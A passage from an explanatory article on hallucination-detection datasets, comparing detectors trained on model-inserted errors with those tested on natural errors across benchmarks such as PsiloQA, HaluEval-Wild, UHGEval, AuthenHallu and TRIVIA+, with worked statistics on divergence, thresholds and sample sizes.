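The training data also contained natural errors. More than half of the chatbot responses in the hand check already contained a hallucination, and GPT-4 had to edit only one detail, so many of its "hallucinated" rewrites probably still contained the chatbot's own mistake as well as the new one. The classifier could have learned from both kinds of error, although the natural errors left in the "correct" rewrites would have made it harder to learn from the natural ones.

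The gain was smaller on BEGIN, a dataset of responses from four older dialogue systems. With three classes instead of two, the classifier trained on GPT-4's rewrites had an F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.459 for one trained on BEGIN-Adv and 0.323 for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. BEGIN-Adv consists of responses a model gave after names or verbs in the source were changed. BEGIN's labels are unreliable, so these scores may understate how well all three methods perform.

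### Were they the same kinds of error?

Training on inserted errors should work better if they resemble natural ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the mix of error types in their training data with the mix in the chatbot's own errors, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *q* is a type's share of inserted errors and *p* its share of natural ones, the divergence is:

sum over all types of *q* ln(*q*/*p*)

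The distance is zero if the two mixes of errors are identical. It was 0.340 for GPT-4's rewrites, 0.671 for HaluEval and 1.527 for FADE. New entities explain most of FADE's distance, as they made up 67.5% of its errors and only 5% of the chatbot's. The closer a dataset's mix was to the chatbot's, the better the detector trained on it performed. This is consistent with the idea that a realistic mix helps, but it doesn't establish it, because the three datasets also differ in style, labels and seed answers.

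The formula also weights each error type by its share of the inserted errors, so it penalises a dataset for containing errors that models rarely make but hardly penalises it for lacking errors that they often make. New entities were 16% of GPT-4's inserted errors and 5% of the natural ones, which adds 0.16 × ln(0.16/0.05), or 0.19. Errors outside the named categories were 5% of the inserted errors and 31% of the natural ones. This gap is larger, but it contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.31), or −0.09, which makes the two mixes look more alike. With *p* and *q* exchanged, the same gap would add 0.57.

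In a training set, missing error types are a bigger problem than overrepresented ones. A detector trained on too many invented names can still recognise a wrong date if its training data included some wrong dates, but it has little to learn from if there were hardly any. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated hallucinations may differ from unintentional ones.

Summarisation researchers encountered this problem before researchers began prompting models to write whole altered answers. FactCC, trained on swapped names, numbers and pronouns, did well above chance on sentences from real summarisation systems. But Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple synthetic errors didn't reflect the mistakes of systems that heavily reword their source, and that detailed human labels were more effective for training.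 *TrueTeacher* (2023) reports that training on ordinary model-written summaries, labelled by a large language model, gave better results than training on edited human summaries.

### When inserted errors are enough in theory

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied the question mathematically in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, using a two-class classifier trained on synthetic examples and then applied to real ones. Their guarantees depend on whether the synthetic examples cover the real ones.

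The basic idea is simple. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. Suppose that no kind of example is more than *C* times as common in real data as in synthetic data. Then:

excess error on real data ≤ *C* × excess error on synthetic data

The worst case is a detector whose misses all fall in the group that the synthetic data underrepresents most. Errors outside the named categories made up 31% of the chatbot's errors but only 5% of the inserted ones, a 6.2-fold difference. If a detector misses 2% of the inserted errors, all of them in this group, it misses 40% of the group. If the chatbot's errors in the group are equally hard to detect, the detector misses 40% of those too. That is 12.4% of all the chatbot's errors, or 6.2 times its miss rate on inserted errors. The true rate could be higher, because errors in such a broad group may have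 little in common.

With full coverage, more synthetic examples also help. Odunlami and colleagues prove a bound for bounded *C* in which the part of the excess error due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The bound is an upper limit, so real detectors may learn faster.

Without full coverage, good results on synthetic errors don't generally guarantee good results on real ones. A flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and wrong about almost everything that data leaves out, and testing it on more synthetic data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. For example, a method that edits single sentences never produces an answer that misleads only by its emphasis, so scores on its output don't measure how a detector handles such answers. Odunlami and colleagues get a guarantee only by assuming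 that neither the classifier's output nor the correct label can change abruptly between similar examples, so that what the classifier learns about one example applies to similar ones.

They also deliberately built a worst case, using pictures of big cats and bears. They had four image generators recreate real photographs, then trained a classifier on the generated images with correct labels and on the real photographs with reversed labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 networks of different designs normally, on generated images alone, the networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real photographs. For one generator, error on its images explained 92% of the variation in error on photographs.

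That is reassuring about ordinary training, but the theory assumes that both kinds of data are labelled by the same rule. Altered answers violate this assumption when an edit fails and leaves a correct answer labelled as a hallucination. The 90 networks were also more alike than the detectors Chen and colleagues compared. They were all image classifiers trained on the same data, so their ranking may be more stable than a ranking of a fine-tuned model, a judge and SelfCheckGPT.

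### Twenty errors in 1,161 reviews

Lin and colleagues tested their detector under more realistic conditions than Zhang and colleagues did, because errors were rare in their test data. They trained it on errors that a model had inserted into reviews for one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and tested it on untouched reviews for another, NeurIPS. Two experts had found 20 errors in these 1,161 reviews, a base rate of 1.7%, without using the detector's output.

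| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The best trained detector found every error, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%. Only 20 of the 272 reviews it flagged contained an error, and its F1 was 0.14. On a test set in which half the reviews had errors, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.90.

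Twenty errors are also too few for a precise estimate of recall. The detector that found all 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 100%, because a detector that catches only 83% of such errors would still find all 20 about one time in 40. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20, which gives an interval of about 62% to 97%. The sample is therefore too small to show which of the two finds more errors, but the difference in false alarms is clear.

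The best way to see what the inserted errors contributed is to compare each trained model with its untrained version. After training, Qwen3-32B found one more error, which could be luck, and raised 85 fewer false alarms, which is far too large a change to be luck. The smaller model also improved on both counts. Lin and colleagues point out that a change of threshold can't explain this, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a model miss more errors.

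However, the gain was smaller on the authentic reviews than on those with inserted errors. On altered NeurIPS reviews, training on ICLR data raised Qwen3-32B's recall from 61% to 85% and cut its false alarm rate from about 35% to about 13%. On the authentic reviews, the false alarm rate fell only from 29.5% to 22.1%. The detector seems to have learned some patterns specific to the altered dataset, possibly including signs of editing.

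Recall had little room to improve, since the untrained model already found 19 of the 20 authentic errors. It found only 61% of the inserted ones, so the authentic errors appear to have been easier. That may be because the two experts, who checked over a thousand reviews against long technical papers, tended to notice the plainest mistakes. If they overlooked subtler ones, the true recall is lower than the table shows, and some of the 252 flags counted as false alarms were correct.

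A second check found a similar precision. Lin and colleagues ran a trained detector on 13,803 authentic reviews, and experts who inspected 200 of the flagged passages confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors. In one, the reviewer wrote that a method should minimise a quantity that the paper sets out to maximise. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper, so the mistake was in the paper rather than the review.

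A detector with 7% precision can still be useful if a more careful check follows. Lin and colleagues suggest using it to narrow 1,161 reviews to 272, which people or a stronger model would then examine. Given Claude Opus 4.7's results, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much cheaper the small detector is and how serious it would be to miss three errors in 20.

The 20 errors in the experiment come from reviews that Lin and colleagues describe as human-written, although they built the benchmark out of concern about language models that help to write reviews. The experiment shows that training on a model's inserted errors can help to find reviewers' mistakes, but it did not test whether this training helps as much with mistakes that models make on their own when writing reviews.

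### Why a threshold may not carry over

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tested a detector on inserted errors, then applied it to natural output that had no human labels. To create the errors, they altered correct English translations of Sinhala text by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites and making similar edits. On a synthetic test set, about half of which was altered, the detector had a sentence-level F1 of 0.963.

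Eight translation systems then translated the same 1,485 Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged 51 translations (3.4%) from the system with the fewest flags and 433 (29.2%) from the one with the most. Nobody checked these translations, so it is unknown how many contained hallucinations. The detector also flagged about 4.5% of the correct human translations in the synthetic test set. That is higher than the 3.4% rate, so all 51 flags could be false alarms. The 433 flags are too many to explain this way, unless that system's style triggers more false alarms.

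Obeysekara and Jayatilleke identify two likely sources of false alarms. The detector may reject a synonym, such as "stated" for "said", because some training labels treated synonyms as errors. It may also flag words that English grammar requires but colloquial Sinhala leaves out, such as the subject of a sentence.

They add that thresholds chosen on balanced synthetic data flag too much real output. The part of this problem that comes from the base rate has an exact correction. Suppose that a detector's score *s* is the true probability of a hallucination when half the answers contain one. At a base rate *b*, the odds become:

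*s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

At a base rate of 3%, a score of 0.5 means a 3% chance of a hallucination, and the chance reaches 50% only at a score of 0.97. If a user flags every answer scoring above 0.5, most of the flagged answers near that threshold will therefore be false alarms, even if the detector was perfectly calibrated on the synthetic data.

The correction works only if natural errors score in the same range as inserted ones, and ordinary correct answers score in the same range as seed answers. If the detector scores many correct synonyms at 0.99, raising the threshold to 0.97 won't stop it from flagging them. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke recommend labelling natural translations by hand and setting the threshold on those.

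## What other ways are there to obtain labelled errors?

Researchers can collect errors that models make on their own instead of inserting errors into correct answers. These errors may be rare, so some researchers make them more likely or choose the answers most likely to contain one. A person or an automated system must then label the answers, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

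### Withholding the source

A model that hasn't seen the passage about the Harrow Street library can't know how lending changed. It may admit this, or it may make up a figure. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, used this weakness to build PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 answers in 14 languages:

1. GPT-4o read passages from Wikipedia and wrote three questions of varying difficulty about each, with correct answers.
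2. Twenty-four language models answered the questions without seeing the passages.
3. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and tagged the words that disagreed with them.
4. Automatic filters removed 6,575 examples, including refusals, faulty tags and questions that made no sense without the passage.

Only about 14,000 of the remaining answers have no tagged error, so around 80% have at least one. The correct and incorrect answers come from the same models and the same kind of prompt, which avoids the main confound in HaluEval, where people wrote most of the correct answers.

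Labelling PsiloQA with GPT-4o cost an estimated $535, or about $0.008 per answer, which is roughly what Zhang and colleagues paid to generate an altered response. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labelling of the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000, or about $0.51 per answer. By these figures, the human labelling cost about 6 times as much in total and 66 times as much per answer, although Rykov and colleagues call PsiloQA more than 17 times cheaper.

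To check GPT-4o's tags, three people marked the hallucinated words in 100 English answers. The researchers measured overlap as the number of characters both sides marked, divided by the number at least one side marked. It averaged 76.8% between pairs of people, and 71.0% between GPT-4o and all the text that any of the three people had marked. GPT-4o therefore located errors fairly well in English, but the check didn't cover the other languages, which make up two thirds of the dataset.

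Withholding the source also changes why models make mistakes. In PsiloQA, they fail because they don't remember a fact. A model that has the library passage might instead confuse children's books with all books, and a detector for systems that always supply a source needs examples of this kind of error. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that some error types may be underrepresented. Their paper lists the answers as "natural", but Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on PsiloQA, now class its errors as elicited.

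### Choosing difficult questions

In *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) started with about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They searched for replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which they took as a sign of a difficult question. They trained a classifier on 4,270 of these questions and an equal number of others, then used it to select 8,067 questions from the whole collection.

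GPT-4 sorted the questions into categories, and people checked its choices. The researchers then put the questions to Alpaca, a weak model from 2023, and discarded any that it answered without hallucinating. They stopped when they had 100 questions in each of five categories:

- requests for information the model can't have
- complex reasoning
- inappropriate content
- requests involving images or sound
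- confused or mistaken questions

The questions are real, but their mix is artificial because they were selected. The first step selects for refusals as well as errors, since ChatGPT's apology may have been the right response. Alpaca's hallucination rate of 99.2% on the finished set mostly reflects the selection. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used in that step, had a rate of 18.6%.

These rates depend on labels from GPT-4, which compared each answer with a reference answer it had written with the help of a web search. Experts checked its labels for 20 answers from each of two models, and agreed with 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 or the experts flagged seven of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, but only one of the seven was flagged by both.

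### Choosing suspicious answers

*UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark of Chinese news writing by giving five language models the opening of a news article and letting them continue it without further instructions. A program kept the three most fluent continuations, then chose the one with the smallest share of keywords that also appeared in the rest of the real article.

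This rule favours continuations that add new material. If a continuation repeats the article's facts but changes 40% to 14%, most of its keywords still match, so the program will probably choose a different one. Liang and colleagues did not tell the models which errors to make, but their selection rule still influenced the mix of errors.

GPT-4 checked the keywords in each chosen continuation against the article, and people reviewed the results:

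| Stage | Continuations |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the program | 17,503 |
| Flagged by GPT-4 | 8,314 |
| Kept after human review | 5,141 |

The reviewers rejected 38% of the continuations that GPT-4 had flagged. Some contained no hallucination, and others repeated earlier text or no longer read like news. Nobody appears to have reviewed the 9,189 that GPT-4 passed, so errors it missed never entered the dataset.

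The nine reviewers all had at least a master's degree in journalism. They received 3 yuan per text on top of their salaries and took about 40 seconds for each. They marked the smallest set of words whose correction would make the sentence true. For example, in a sentence that calls *Journey to the West* an American novel, they would mark only "American".

Liang and colleagues argue that inserted errors can't fully reflect real use, but they acknowledge that they didn't compare inserted errors with natural ones. Their dataset pairs each hallucinated continuation with the article's real next sentence. Even though the errors are natural, a detector trained on these pairs could learn to tell journalists' writing from a language model's rather than to detect hallucinations.

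### Labelling real conversations

The dataset closest to ordinary use is AuthenHallu, from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025). It contains 400 conversations, each with two questions and two responses, taken from a public collection of one million conversations that people had with language models between April and August 2023.

To make labelling manageable, the researchers kept only English conversations of exactly this length, and removed those with very short or very long questions, harmful content or redacted names. They then grouped the questions by topic and dropped the groups about stories and code, which are hard to judge objectively. This left about 25,600 conversations. They sampled each topic in proportion to its size, choosing the conversations nearest its centre, so unusual questions are probably underrepresented.

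Of the 800 responses, 251 (31.4%) contained hallucinations. This rate is for models from 2023 and is far higher than the 4.8% OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking, although the two studies also count errors differently.

Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. They also defined hallucination broadly. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, they labelled the response a hallucination because it didn't address the request. Responses that conflict with the user's input make up 85 of the 251 hallucinations, and some of these may contain no false or unsupported statement.

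### How TRIVIA+ was built

Chen and colleagues combined question selection with much more human labelling. They took questions and source texts from five existing datasets and had a large commercial model answer them. They kept only the questions where that model's answer had a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, below 0.1. They also had two smaller models answer the same questions.

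The 18 annotators labelled each sentence as supported by the source, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary (a remark that makes no relevant claim). In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two labelled it. The team then used a statistical model to identify the least accurate annotators and removed several of them. Three people labelled each of the remaining answers, about two thirds of the total.

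If the source contradicts or does not mention even one claim in an answer, the whole answer is unfaithful. In an example about the Battle of Gettysburg, the model gives the right dates and place but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The source does not include that figure, so the answer counts as a hallucination.

If there were only two labels and the annotators, who were right about 77% of the time alone, made their mistakes independently, pairs who agreed would have been right more often than the measured 89%:

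0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92%

With four labels, the figure would be even higher, because two people who were both wrong would often choose different labels. The annotators therefore seem to have made some of the same mistakes.

Mistakes also build up over an answer. If the final sentence-level labels wrongly flag 5% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, a faithful three-sentence answer has a 14% chance of being labelled wrongly.

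Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap filter may leave out subtle errors. To check for bias, they compared detectors on answers with ROUGE below 0.01 and answers with ROUGE from 0.01 to 0.1. The fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.775 on the first group and 0.723 on the second, and the other two detectors' scores changed less. They conclude that the filter doesn't favour errors that are easier to detect. But both groups passed the filter, so the comparison can't show how detectors would handle the errors the filter removed, such as an answer that matches the correct one except for a single number.

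### Natural data has shortcuts too

Differences between the source datasets distort TRIVIA+, as well as the filter. Hallucination rates range from 14.4% on questions about COVID-19 to 50.0% on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph. Ranking answers only by the hallucination rate of their source dataset gives an AUROC of about 0.66, so a detector would score well above chance just by recognizing the type of question. The detectors' scores on TRIVIA+ ranged from 0.73 to 0.80.

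A detector can also guess the label from which model wrote the answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that hallucination rates in RAGTruth's question-answering data ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, so a detector could do well on that data by recognizing Llama's style. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns of a similar problem with RAGTruth's tasks, because hallucinations are much more common when models turn structured data into text.

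These patterns are real, unlike the extra words that HaluEval's prompt allows, but they still mislead if the detector's users have a different mix of models or tasks. Reporting AUROC separately for each model and task removes most of the advantage they give.

### Natural errors can have wrong labels

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports 1,546 cases where a revised set of labels for RAGTruth differs from the original human labels. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucination. The most common additions were unsupported generalizations, followed by errors in numbers or logic. The revised labels may also contain mistakes, but a disagreement of this size shows that careful annotation still leaves some labels open to dispute.

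Annotators agree much more when they have a verified answer to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on hallucination detection, two annotators labelled responses from 17 models using verified answers and supporting evidence. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.59 for AuthenHallu and 0.46 for TRIVIA+. This method is limited to questions whose answers someone has already verified, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots.

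### What each method gives up

| Method | Control over error type | Location of the error | Labels | Cost | Closeness to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers | High if the prompt names a type | Often known from the edit | Assumed, unless someone checks | Under $0.01 per answer, unchecked | Low |
| Withheld source (Rykov and colleagues) | Low | Words tagged by GPT-4o | One model, with a small human check | Under $0.01 per answer for labelling | Real mistakes, unusual conditions |
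| Difficult questions (Zhu and colleagues) | Only through question categories | Not marked | GPT-4 with a reference answer | People check the questions | Real questions, unusual mix |
| Suspicious continuations (Liang and colleagues) | Low | Keywords | GPT-4, then people | Salary plus 3 yuan per text | Free writing, selected for low overlap |
| Low-overlap questions (Chen and colleagues) | Low | Sentences | Usually two to six people | Several human readings per answer | Ordinary answers, selected questions |
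| Real conversations (Ren and colleagues) | None | Not marked | Three people for half, one for the rest | People read every response | High, within the filters |

Price alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer altered answers for training. When a builder has a source or a reference answer, using a model to label natural or elicited errors can cost about as little as inserting errors. Altered answers have a clearer advantage when the builder needs a particular type of error or must know exactly where it is.

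### Combining inserted and natural errors

A builder can use altered answers for training, where some faults are tolerable, and pay people to label a smaller natural test set. Zhang and colleagues did this with chatbot responses, and Lin and colleagues with peer reviews.

*OptArgus* (2026) tests its detector on both inserted and natural errors. The detector looks for mistakes in optimization models, the sets of equations and constraints that a language model writes from a description of a planning problem. One test set contains correct models and measures false alarms. A second contains models with a single inserted error and shows which known errors the detector misses. A third contains the output of several language models on the same 484 problems, labelled by experts, and tests whether the results hold for natural errors. Harder problems would have made the third set more demanding, but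 they are also much harder for experts to label.

### How many natural errors does a test need?

Suppose a detector's recall is near 80% and a builder wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If *p* is the recall and *d* the margin of error, the number of errors needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

Only answers that contain an error count towards recall, so the number of answers to label is 246 divided by the base rate:

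| Base rate | Answers to label for about 246 errors |
|---|---|
| 31.4%, as in AuthenHallu | 780 |
| 5% | 4,920 |
| 1.7%, as in the peer reviews | 14,300 |

At $0.20 per label, labelling 4,920 answers would cost $984 with one label each and $2,952 with three. Answers with long sources would cost more to label. The number of errors found will also vary by chance, so the builder should plan for about 5,450 answers to be 95% sure of finding at least 246 errors.

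AuthenHallu's 251 errors are just enough by this calculation, although they come from only 163 conversations. Errors in the same conversation may be similar, so they provide less information than unrelated ones. With 20 errors, as in the peer reviews, the same formula gives a margin of about 18 points. Halving the margin from five points to 2.5 requires four times as many errors. A builder who wants a margin of five points for each type of error needs about 246 of each.

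The calculation assumes correct labels, and when errors are rare, even careful annotators can distort the estimate. Suppose they find all 246 errors among the 4,920 answers but also wrongly flag 2% of the 4,674 correct ones. Those 93 correct answers would make up 27% of the 339 labelled as hallucinations. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would then have a measured recall of only 61%. Checking the 339 flagged answers a second time would remove most of the wrong labels with little extra work.

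Running a detector first and labelling only the answers it flags saves money, but it leaves out the errors the detector misses. If 250 of 5,000 answers are wrong, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 675 answers, 200 of them wrong, and people would never see the other 50 errors. If the builder then tested the same detector on the labelled answers, its recall would appear to be 100%.

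Labelling a random fifth of the 4,325 unflagged answers fixes the bias. The builder would expect to find about 10 errors in that sample and would count each one five times. This takes 1,540 labels in total instead of 5,000, but it makes the recall estimate less precise, with a 95% range of roughly 72% to 90%.
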